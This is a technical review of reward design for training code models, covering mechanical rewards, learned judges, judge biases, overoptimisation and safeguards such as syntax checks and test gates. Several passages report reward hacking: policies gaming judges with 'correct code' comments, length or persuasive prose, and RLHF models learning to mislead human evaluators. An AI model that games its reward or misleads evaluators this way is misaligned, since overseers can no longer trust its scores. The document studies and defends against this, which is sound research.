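Ouyang and colleagues compared five mechanical rewards on 1,438 hard problems from AceCoder's collection. The format reward checks that the output contains code, and the syntax reward checks that the code parses. The similarity reward measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution. The static reward is the score from Pylint, which flags likely faults and poor style in Python code. The execution reward is the share of tests passed, so it already gives partial credit.

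The table shows the average of their five benchmark scores, in percent. HumanEval and MBPP each count twice, once with their original tests and once with larger test sets.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Format | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
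| Static check | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Execution | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Static checking beat execution on average for three of the four models, but the lead on Seed-Coder was only about 0.1 points. Of the 20 comparisons between the two rewards, static checking scored higher in 12, lower in 7 and the same in 1. Many of the differences are tiny. On HumanEval, for example, Seed-Coder scored 85.4% with static checking and 84.8% with execution, a difference of one problem out of 164. Every run used the same random seed, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary with the seed.

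The larger leads, of 3.3 and 2.0 points, are on the two diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. Reward scaling was off for both, so a reward with a wider spread would also have produced larger updates, which may explain part of the difference between static checking and execution on these models.

A good Pylint score is also a poor substitute for the goal, because a tidy program can compute the wrong thing. Static checking lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's average by about a point. The main practical advantage of static checking is speed, because executing the programs roughly doubled training time for the two ordinary language models compared with the format and syntax rewards.

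Adding denser rewards to the execution reward didn't help Qwen2.5-Coder on average. Four combinations averaged between 71.1 and 72.2, all below the 72.6 from execution alone. On DiffuCoder, the same combinations scored 46.4 to 50.7, well below the starting model. For both models, introducing the rewards one at a time, from format to execution, worked better than combining them. This brought DiffuCoder back to 54.0 and matched execution alone on Qwen2.5-Coder.

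When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on easier problems, the format reward, which it earned merely for producing code, raised its average by 0.8 points. The execution reward, which required the code to pass tests, raised it by the same amount. This result is hard to explain by anything the rewards measured.

### The control that these comparisons need

Even a reward that carries no information about correctness can improve some models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so only the additional 7.7 points clearly depended on the reward being tied to correctness.

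They trace the effect to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a probability, which can lead random rewards to strengthen habits the model already has. If the limit is a 20% increase, a choice with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a choice at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1. One such habit in this model was writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers that did so rose from 65% to more than 90%.

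This effect makes it risky to credit a judge with all of a policy's improvement over its starting model. It could also bias a comparison between a judge and tests. A judge's scores produce updates even when every attempt fails the tests. If updates strengthen useful habits whatever the reward measures, part of the judge's lead could come from the larger number of updates.

Shuffling the judge's scores among the rollouts in each group would separate the two explanations. The shuffled scores have the same spread and produce just as many updates, but they don't indicate which rollout is better. For a hybrid reward, the researcher would shuffle the scores separately among passes and among failures to keep the test results intact. If a policy trained on shuffled scores also outperforms one trained on the tests, the judge's ranking of rollouts can't fully explain the judge's advantage.

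Wu and colleagues ran a control similar to this one, giving failed repairs random scores, and the gain disappeared. CodeScaler's large lead over the unmodified Skywork reward model, which also gave graded scores, is weaker evidence of the same kind. It suggests most of CodeScaler's improvement depended on what its scores measured, but it doesn't show where the much smaller lead over tests came from.

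Shao and colleagues also found that random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so repeating a comparison outside the Qwen family is a useful second check. CodeScaler's published comparisons all use Qwen policies. HERO also beat the answer checker on OctoThinker-8B, a Llama-based model, so HERO's advantage is harder to attribute to a peculiarity of Qwen.

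## What does a learned judge reward besides correctness?

A reward model trained on test results can give different scores to programs that all pass, while a test suite rewards them equally. Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler gave an average score of 10.94 to programs that passed their tests and 3.77 to programs that failed. They put the gap at 1.71 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.2 points among programs with the same test result. If half the programs passed, differences among programs with the same result would account for about 58% of the variation in scores. Some of this 58% reflects differences between tasks, which GRPO removes by comparing attempts at the same task. The rest can influence training, and it is the only variation that can when every attempt at a task passes.

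This extra variation can come from four sources:

- knowledge of programming that the judge's underlying language model gained before it saw any test results
- partial credit for programs that are nearly right
- qualities that people want in code but tests rarely check, such as readability and security
- features with no bearing on quality, such as length, confident comments or a familiar style

### Knowledge from the judge's own pretraining

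Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler judges of three sizes and used each one to train a policy. Training with tests gave an average score of 37.01. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge did worse, at 35.40, the 4-billion-parameter judge about equalled tests, at 37.20, and only the 8-billion-parameter judge had a clear lead, at 38.56. A larger model starts with more knowledge of programming, but it can also learn more from the same labelled pairs, so these results don't show that the earlier knowledge made the difference.

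A more direct comparison used HumanEval-X, a set of short tasks in five programming languages. The researchers sampled eight programs per task and had a reward model pick one. Skywork, the reward model that CodeScaler started from, raised the success rate over a single attempt by an average of 3.7 points, and CodeScaler raised it by 4.4. So most of CodeScaler's ability to recognise good programs on these tasks was present before it was trained on test results. But policies trained on Skywork's scores did much worse than policies trained on tests, so that ability wasn't enough to make Skywork a good training reward.

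CodeScaler might outperform tests because its scores are a better reward, or because training transfers knowledge from a second model, much like distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. The policy started from Qwen3-8B-Base, while Skywork builds on Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same base model. The policy could therefore be picking up abilities that the finished model gained from Alibaba's later training. This is less likely with the 14B policy, which was larger than the judge, but a small finished model can still have abilities that a larger base model lacks.

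Two controls would help to separate these explanations. The first is to build the judge from the policy's own starting model and train it on the same pairs. If the lead remains, it doesn't depend on a second model's pretraining. The second is to train the policy to imitate solutions written by the judge's parent model before reinforcement learning, and then compare the two rewards. If the lead disappears, the judge was probably supplying knowledge that the policy could have learned more simply by imitation.

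Some earlier experiments come close to the first control. SWE-RM shared a base model with the policy it helped to train, although it had also learned from rollouts by Claude. Wu and colleagues' policy ranked its own failed attempts, using the developers' patch as a guide. Both hybrid rewards still beat tests alone. In mathematics, Gao and colleagues' reward model shared its policy's starting model, but its scores for whole solutions added nothing. A second model's knowledge is therefore not always necessary, but no experiment of this kind has tested whether CodeScaler's lead depends on it. The question matters most to developers of the strongest models, who lack a more knowledgeable model to use as a judge.

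### Partial credit for nearly right programs

Most of the benefit of adding a judge to tests or checkers has come from ranking failed attempts, both in HERO and in Wu and colleagues' work on repair agents. In principle, a judge can rank them better than the share of tests passed can. For example, a program may use the right algorithm but fail every test because it separates its results with commas instead of spaces. One small change would fix it, whereas a program that always prints 0 may pass several tests without being close to correct.

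Direct measurements of this ability are less encouraging. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained judges to reason in writing and then pick the one correct program from a list of two to five attempts at a contest problem. The wrong programs passed at most half of their tests in the ordinary lists and 70 to 90% in the hard ones. The researchers also had the judges compare the programs in pairs, and measured how well the resulting order matched the order by share of tests passed, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

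| Judge size | Picks the correct program, ordinary lists | Picks the correct program, hard lists | Rank correlation, ordinary lists | Rank correlation, hard lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49.6% | 40.7% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 7B | 74.8% | 53.1% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 14B | 88.0% | 66.8% | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Guessing would find the correct program 32.1% of the time. The correlations overstate how well the judges order failures, because every list also contains a correct program. A judge that always put the correct program first and ordered the others at random would have an average correlation of about 0.64 over lists of these lengths. The best judge scored below that, so its correlation could come entirely from recognising correct programs. Training rewarded the judges only for picking the correct program, and a judge trained to rank failures might do better.

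*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) reports a similar weakness in reward models that give a single score. (Ye, Liu and colleagues' work on generated tests is a different *Themis*.) Most reward models could not distinguish degrees of correctness on 37 pairs built around programs that passed most but not all of their tests.

If judges rank near misses this poorly, something else must explain the gains from ranking failures. Wu and colleagues' judge could compare attempts with the developers' patch, which makes progress easier to recognise. Some of HERO's gains may have come from rewarding correct answers that the checker had rejected, rather than from partial credit.

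### Qualities that tests leave out

Paul and colleagues built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages to test how reward models score code on five criteria. Many of the pairs came from changes that developers had merged into GitHub projects, and the version after the change counted as the better one. Several language models confirmed that each of these changes served a single purpose, such as closing a security hole. Paul and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which accept an instruction naming the criterion to apply. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better program got the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

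| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCoder's, 7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Skywork, 8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Themis, 8B, trained on correctness only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Themis, 8B, trained on all five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

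CodeScaler scored the more readable program higher almost three-quarters of the time, although the labels in its final training came from test results. That training slightly lowered its accuracy on readability and security, so the preference must have come from Skywork. A policy trained on CodeScaler's scores probably earns some reward for readability and security, even though nobody asked for those qualities.

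Changes that improve readability or security often also change what the program does, so the pairs don't cleanly separate these qualities from correctness. Paul and colleagues say this overlap is why training on correctness carries over to the other criteria. Their model trained only on correctness pairs picked the more secure program 75.6% of the time.

The full Themis model judged readability more accurately when the instruction named only that criterion (86.1%) than when it listed all five (82.5%). A developer could use such a model to reward a chosen quality, whereas CodeScaler inherits whatever its parent model learned. The main Themis experiments test scoring and ranking, so they don't show whether a policy trained on these scores would write more readable or more secure code.

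Two studies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, give an idea of how much tests miss. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one got the core behaviour wrong. The researchers estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, while the whole task had taken the original developer 1.3 hours. Poor documentation and formatting faults were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones, so in this small sample the test results were almost no help in predicting them.

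METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the exercise with people who maintain the projects. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68%, so METR adjusted the models' results for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the models' patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches over style or project standards, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the fault. The models had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what they can do.

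A judge that penalised these faults would be closer to what the maintainers want than the tests are. Merge decisions could supply its training labels, but they miss problems too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that, in most cases, the tests merged with the fix also pass on the slow version, so they can't confirm that the code got faster.

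The training experiments graded the final policies with tests, so they could hardly have detected an improvement in these qualities. A maintainer comparing the policies' patches might have noticed a difference.

### Length, style and confident comments

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how much superficial features change a judge's verdict. They took one correct and one wrong program for each of 200 beginner contest problems in each of five languages, and removed all comments. They then made one kind of edit at a time, without changing what the program did, and asked six language models whether each program was correct. The simplest edit added the comment "correct code" at the top. The table gives the results for Python.

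| Judge | Correct programs accepted, before and after | Wrong programs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |

A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs from 84.7% to 60.5%. Replacing variable names with 24 random letters made most judges more lenient, although it makes code harder for people to read.

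Length had a less consistent effect. Adding one unused function at the top of the program moved verdicts in both directions. Adding eight made the average Python program about six times as long and raised the share of wrong programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 37% to 53%. Moon and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity. Asking the judge to write test cases first roughly halved the average shift on wrong programs, but it also lowered accuracy on the unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

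The "correct code" comment made the judge more likely to accept both right and wrong programs. If every rollout in a group carried the comment, GRPO would subtract most of its effect. But if the policy wrote it only occasionally, those rollouts would score above the rest of their group, and training would make the comment more common.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) varied how a judge's prompt described code without changing the code itself. The judge compared two answers, and a note in the prompt described one of them as, for example, a refined revision or the work of a well-known model. These notes raised the judge's accuracy when they favoured the correct answer and lowered it, often sharply, when they favoured the wrong one. A note about rich formatting and trivia reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit-test writing from 77.5% to 62.5%. A policy can't edit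 the judge's prompt, but if the judge reads an agent's closing message, the agent can make similar claims there.

Moon's and Zhao's judges were general language models prompted to grade, and most of Moon's date from 2024. There is less evidence on trained reward models. RM-Bench, which tests them on chat, mathematics, safety and code, pairs right and wrong answers written in plainer or more elaborate styles. CodeScaler scored the right answer higher in 92.5% of pairs where style favoured it and 71.8% where style favoured the wrong answer. Skywork's figures were 91.8% and 67.0%, so training on test results narrowed the gap from about 25 points to 21.

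Aletheia includes a set of contest programs edited to make the wrong ones look better and the correct ones look worse. Paul and colleagues used this set to test the reward models that Zhu and colleagues had used for training, so the two papers' results can be compared. The last column shows the average score of an 8B policy trained on DeepCoder problems with each reward model.

| Judge | Accuracy on edited Python pairs | Accuracy on ordinary correctness pairs | Score when picking the best of eight | Trained policy |
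|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 57.7 | 87.3 | 41.2 | 29.33 |
| AceCoder's, 7B | 63.0 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 65.0 | 80.9 | 38.2 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 74.2 | 85.6 | 39.8 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 75.4 | 87.4 | 44.2 | 38.56 |

Ranking the five judges by accuracy on the edited pairs gives the same order as ranking them by the quality of the policies they trained. Neither ordinary accuracy nor skill at picking the best program gives that order, and Skywork, for example, came second on both but trained the worst policy. Resistance to superficial edits may therefore matter more for training than the usual measures. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just five judges, three of them come from one project, and the edited pairs also test general skill at judging contest programs.

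Venkatkrishna and colleagues' own judges allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison, in which the amount of reasoning made a large difference. A 14B judge trained with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning picked the correct program 73.2% of the time on ordinary lists and 58.1% on edited ones. With up to 16,384 tokens, the figures were 88.0% and 83.7%.

Before this work on automated judges, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with people as the judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct. On programming problems from APPS, training didn't make the model better at the task, but the rate at which people accepted wrong programs rose by 18.3%. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones more often passed the few tests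 the evaluators wrote. A style that wins approval may be untidy, so a developer who looks only for extra comments and polished formatting could miss it.

### Measuring what the score adds

Final benchmark scores can't distinguish between these sources. Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that a policy's improvement is a poor measure of reward quality because it also depends on what the starting model could already do and on how the optimisation went. They cite as evidence the models that improved under random rewards.

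A more direct method starts by holding the test result fixed. For each task, the researcher splits the rollouts into those that pass a thorough test suite and those that fail, and looks at how the scores vary inside each set. A simple model of the score is

score = task average + b · pass + c₁ · feature₁ + c₂ · feature₂ + … + remainder

where pass is 1 or 0, and the features might be length, number of comments or a linter's rating. A large c for length means that longer programs score higher even among programs with the same test result.

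Such a correlation doesn't show that length itself earned the score, since longer programs may also handle more cases. To isolate the effect of one feature, we can edit only that feature, rerun the tests to confirm that the result hasn't changed, and score the program again. We can then compare the change in score with the average gap between passing and failing programs. If deleting a program's comments lowered its CodeScaler score by 0.9, the change would be about an eighth of the average gap of 7.17. That would hardly matter in a group with both passes and failures, but it would determine every advantage in a group of eight passing programs that differed only in their comments.

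Different edits and comparisons pick out different sources:

- Planting a real fault that the task's own tests miss shows whether the judge knows something those tests don't.
- Among failures, comparing the scores with the number of lines that need changing shows whether the judge gives partial credit for closeness.
- Among passes, comparing the scores with the verdicts of maintainers who don't see them shows whether the judge rewards what developers want.
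- Any edit that changes the score but neither the program's behaviour nor the maintainers' verdict exposes an irrelevant feature.

No published experiment appears to trace one feature from a judge's scores to the code that a trained policy writes, though several studies have done parts of this, mostly on different judges. Moon and colleagues edited one feature at a time while holding correctness fixed, but they didn't train a policy on the judges they tested. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also edited programs, but they trained judges rather than policies. Wu and colleagues, like the HERO team, varied the reward in training separately among failures and among passes, which showed where the benefit arose but not which features produced it. Zhu and colleagues compared the scores of passing programs with those of failing ones. The AceCoder comparison and DeepSeek's 2024 comparison report only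 the policies' final scores.

### Contamination or part of the task?

On one view, anything a judge rewards beyond the test result contaminates the reward. A pass has a fixed meaning, and anyone can check it by rerunning the tests. Adding a learned score makes the reward also depend on preferences that nobody chose and nobody can fully list, like the ones CodeScaler inherited from Skywork. If the tests leave out something important, the developer can add a check for it, such as a time limit, a security scan or a linter. These checks can fail too, but the developer can see what each one measures and switch it off.

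The other reading is that the tests never covered the whole task. Developers usually write tests to catch particular faults and rely on a reviewer to notice the rest. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, and some of their reasons, such as verbose code, are hard to write as a rule. Training on tests alone can reinforce these faults, because code that passes gets full reward even if nobody would want to maintain it.

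The evidence supports each reading for different features, and code comments show why it is hard to choose between them. Zhu and colleagues passed only the extracted code to CodeScaler, so their policy couldn't raise its reward by writing persuasive prose around the code. The extraction steps they describe don't remove comments. Removing them would stop a policy from raising its reward by labelling its own work correct, but it would also stop the judge from rewarding documentation, which most of the passing patches in METR's first study lacked. Losing that documentation matters little for contest problems, since nobody will maintain the program. For an agent working on a shared repository, documentation is part of the job, and a developer would do better to keep the comments and measure how much a false one raises the score.

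## When does training against a learned judge fail, and what prevents it?

A learned judge is most reliable on outputs like those it was trained on. Training against the judge moves the policy away from those outputs and towards whatever scores highest, which includes outputs the judge overrates. Past some point, the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

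### The shape of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for models that follow written instructions. (Leo Gao is not the Gao who led the 2024 study of step scores in mathematics.) Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter model.

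They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The KL divergence is zero when two policies give every output the same probability, and it grows as they differ. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gains and β governs how fast the judge's errors eat into them. For picking the best of n finished answers, the curve was d(α − βd).

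The first curve peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. A run that stops at half the peak distance gets about 85% of the maximum gain, while one that continues to twice the peak distance keeps about 61%.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

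A 2026 successor asks how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a task. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise the ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by about 10%.

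Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true scores and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score achievable with each judge grew roughly with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. But they only selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a policy, so their results don't cover errors that build up over many updates.

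Both studies used judges of general answers, and a judge trained on test results may behave differently. CodeScaler's policy was still improving after 650 steps, so any peak would come later.

### A collapse and a slow decline

In the CodeScaler study, Zhu and colleagues also trained the 8B policy on the enlarged set of 44,000 problems with the Skywork and AceCoder reward models, and both runs failed. With Skywork, the responses became extremely long and the reward dropped rapidly. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 30.98, compared with 39.60 for CodeScaler. With AceCoder, the run did not collapse, but performance declined continuously during training. The reported average of 32.43 is still above the starting model's 24.96, so performance must have improved before it declined.

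The Skywork run looks more like unstable training than successful exploitation of the judge. On the classic overoptimisation curve, the policy should earn a high score from its judge, but here that score fell too. AceCoder's steady decline is closer to what overoptimisation predicts. The larger set of problems didn't help either, since AceCoder's policy had averaged 33.19 on the original 24,000.

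Training collapsed when it used a poorly calibrated early version of SWE-RM. In another run, a learned mathematics judge approved gibberish from the policy, even though the judge could read the reference answer.

### Invalid code with a high score

A judge can also miss severe damage that training against it did not cause. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of three models on 421 short Python problems. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two copies of it trained further with GRPO, one with rewards from running tests and the other with rewards from a strong language model acting as judge. The original study had saved 32 answers per problem from each model. Fetanat generated 128 new ones from the released model files on different hardware.

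A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, graded the answers by reading them alongside a reference solution. The judge's scores below estimate how often it would approve at least one of 32 answers to a problem. An answer counts as invalid if it contains no code or if Python can't parse the code.

| Model | Invalid answers, first run | Invalid answers, second run | Judge's score, first run | Judge's score, second run |
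|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | 0.39% | 0.40% | 95.96% | 96.10% |
| Trained on tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.72% | 92.70% |
| Trained on a judge | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.67% | 93.95% |

About two-thirds of the judge-trained model's answers could no longer run, and its score fell by less than three points. Nearly all of the invalid answers had an extra or mismatched closing bracket.

The results don't show that training on a judge produces broken code, because the model trained on tests broke almost as badly, and both models had written valid code more than 99% of the time in the first run. Something went wrong between the runs, perhaps in the model files or in how the software loaded them, but the surviving records don't show the cause.

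This judge reacted weakly to broken code, approving 60.6% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers and 83.4% of its valid ones. Fetanat confirmed this by adding one extra bracket to answers from the untrained copy. The judge approved 84.1% of those answers before the change and 60.2% after it. A smaller judge from the same family did better on the judge-trained model, approving 30.4% of its invalid answers and 81.6% of its valid ones.

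Allowing many attempts hid much of the damage, because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves any one of them. Under this judge, the judge-trained model scored 16 points below the untrained copy on single answers, but the gap was only 0.7 points with 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning scores every answer separately, so this judge would have given valid code an average reward about 0.23 higher than invalid code. That would push a policy towards valid code, but much less strongly than tests, which approved none of the 70,239 invalid answers.

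### DeepSeek's change of course

In June 2024, Qihao Zhu and colleagues at DeepSeek chose a learned reward model over raw test results for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. But in January 2025, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, citing the risk of reward hacking.

Scale may explain part of the change. R1-Zero, the first version of R1, trained on about 5.3 million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as a standard 250-step CodeScaler run. A longer run gives the model far more chances to earn rewards from a flaw in the judge that hardly matters in a short run. DeepSeek's warning is specifically about large-scale training, so CodeScaler's success in shorter runs doesn't refute it.

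The company did use reward models for general requests, where no mechanical check exists. To build the helpfulness model, it compared each pair of answers four times in randomised order, averaged the results, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language model hacked this reward model in the run where performance on Codeforces fell. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training.

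DeepSeek also gave up on scoring individual reasoning steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts its reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Setlur and colleagues did get gains from step rewards, which suggests that "inevitably" is too strong, although their runs were much smaller than DeepSeek's.

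Other companies have made different choices. Moonshot used a reward model for mathematics in Kimi k1.5, released in the same month as R1, and Alibaba had combined one with an answer checker the year before. In the more than 50 papers that Masud and colleagues surveyed, the reward for writing, translating and repairing code comes mainly from running it. Learned and similarity-based rewards replace this reward mostly where the code can't run, as when a model completes a fragment. Most of those papers describe research projects, and the few company reports date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how laboratories train their strongest models in late 2026.

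### Checking validity before the judge scores

The simplest safeguard is to keep broken code away from the judge. In CodeScaler's version, the software looks for a single complete block of code and checks that it parses. If either check fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise the judge's raw score z becomes

reward = ln(1 + eᶻ)

which is always above zero. A raw score of −3 becomes about 0.05, and a raw score of 4 becomes about 4.02. Without this step, a valid program with a negative score could earn less than an unreadable one.

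Zhu and colleagues added the syntax check and the zero floor to the unmodified Skywork reward model and trained the 8B policy on DeepCoder again. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 18.50 to 20.74, and it gained between 2.0 and 4.2 points on each of the other three benchmarks. Training on tests gave 23.60 on LiveCodeBench, so the safeguard closed less than half of the gap. They tested the two parts only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

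The same check would have exposed the damage in Fetanat's second run. When answers also had to parse to be approved, the judge-trained model's score on single answers fell from 68.1% to 27.6%, while the untrained copy's hardly changed. Only 11.4% of the judge-trained model's answers passed the tests, but that figure is unfairly low because many problems didn't give the function name the tests expected.

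### Letting the judge score only programs that pass

A stricter safeguard uses the tests as a gate. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a reward model to score the reasoning a policy writes before its program, and counted that score only when the program passed every test:

reward = format + pass + (pass × reasoning score)

The format and pass terms are each 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. Masud and colleagues describe the same gate under the name Posterior-GRPO.

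Suppose that two of four well-formatted attempts pass, with reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two fail, with scores of 0.95 and 0.2. Adding the three terms without the gate gives the first failure an advantage of about −0.22, so training barely discourages it. With the gate, both failures get −0.97. The gate makes a larger difference when all four attempts fail, because without it the advantages depend only on the reasoning scores, and the policy can learn to write impressive reasoning for programs that don't work. With the gate, the group produces no update.

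Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4 on a set of coding benchmarks before training, 54.9 after training on tests, and 58.5 with the gated reward. The judge behind this gain was weak by the usual measure, picking the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs. A gate limits the harm a mediocre judge can do, which may be why this one was still useful. The judge was trained on reasoning that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote and then deliberately improved or worsened, so some of the gain may also come from that model's knowledge.

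The gate stops the judge from ranking failed attempts, the source of nearly all the benefit for HERO and for Wu and colleagues' repair agents. ReCode's gain, by contrast, can come only from ranking successful attempts. The results may differ because ReCode scored the reasoning, while the other two scored answers or patches. Even with the gate, the judge's scores alone determine the update when every attempt passes, just as an ungated judge's do when every attempt fails.

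*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compared gated and ungated versions of a similar reward for a model that writes tests to expose bugs. The ungated version led to reward hacking. The paper adopted a gated version, which adds the judge's score only if the model's output is correct and its test exposes the bug. A gate needs a mechanical check for every training task, so it can't help a developer who turned to a judge because the tasks have no tests.

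### Retraining the judge on the policy's new outputs

If a judge fails because the policy has moved away from its training data, the obvious remedy is to collect new data. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer retrains the judge so that k judges each cover an equal part of the distance. The true score rises by

β · d · log k

At the distance where the gain from a single judge would peak, four judges used in succession would give about 2.4 times that gain. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for each judge and that distances add up, and the researchers did not test it. The best support from code is more modest. Cao and He's method scored about two points higher when the critic learned alongside the policy. CodeScaler's main ablations don't isolate the benefit of drawing its training data from a policy's rollouts.

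Retraining on current outputs can also make a judge worse, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show. They consider tasks where success has two parts, such as a correct answer written inside a box, and a judge meant to check only one of them. Suppose that developers monitor the box-checking judge by its AUC against overall success. Then

AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

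where q is the share of failed outputs that do have a box. A_own is how well the judge separates successes from outputs without a box, and A_cross is how well it separates successes from boxed wrong answers. A perfect box-checker has an A_own of 1 and an A_cross of one half, which gives an AUC of 1 − q/2. As the policy learns to use the box, nearly all the remaining failures are boxed wrong answers, so q approaches 1 and the perfect checker's AUC sinks towards chance.

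This happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. During training, the share of boxed answers rose from 42% to 98%. The box-checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still detect an unboxed answer almost every time.

A developer who saw that fall might retrain the judge on the policy's latest outputs, which contain almost no unboxed answers. When Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a judge this way in an experiment on electrocardiogram data, it became worse at spotting the fault the policy had learned to avoid, including in outputs from a model the judge had not seen. Keeping examples of that fault in the training data prevented the damage. They did not test code generation, but the lesson carries over easily, so a code judge's training data should keep some of the crude mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. CodeScaler's developers discarded rollouts from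 the first 100 steps, where such mistakes are most common, and relied on a separate syntax check to catch invalid code.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Writing out its reasoning may make a judge less swayed by a program's surface features. Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared judges trained with and without long reasoning, both limited to 4,096 tokens. Averaged over their four test sets, the 14B judge picked the correct program 62.7% of the time with long reasoning and 54.3% without. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens made this judge much harder to mislead, but each training step took more than four times as much compute.

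Smaller judges gained less from long reasoning. At the 4,096-token limit, it lowered the 7B judge's accuracy from 52.2% to 44.0% on programs edited to mislead it. This test is the most similar to a policy searching for the judge's weaknesses, so reasoning within that limit may not make a small judge safer.

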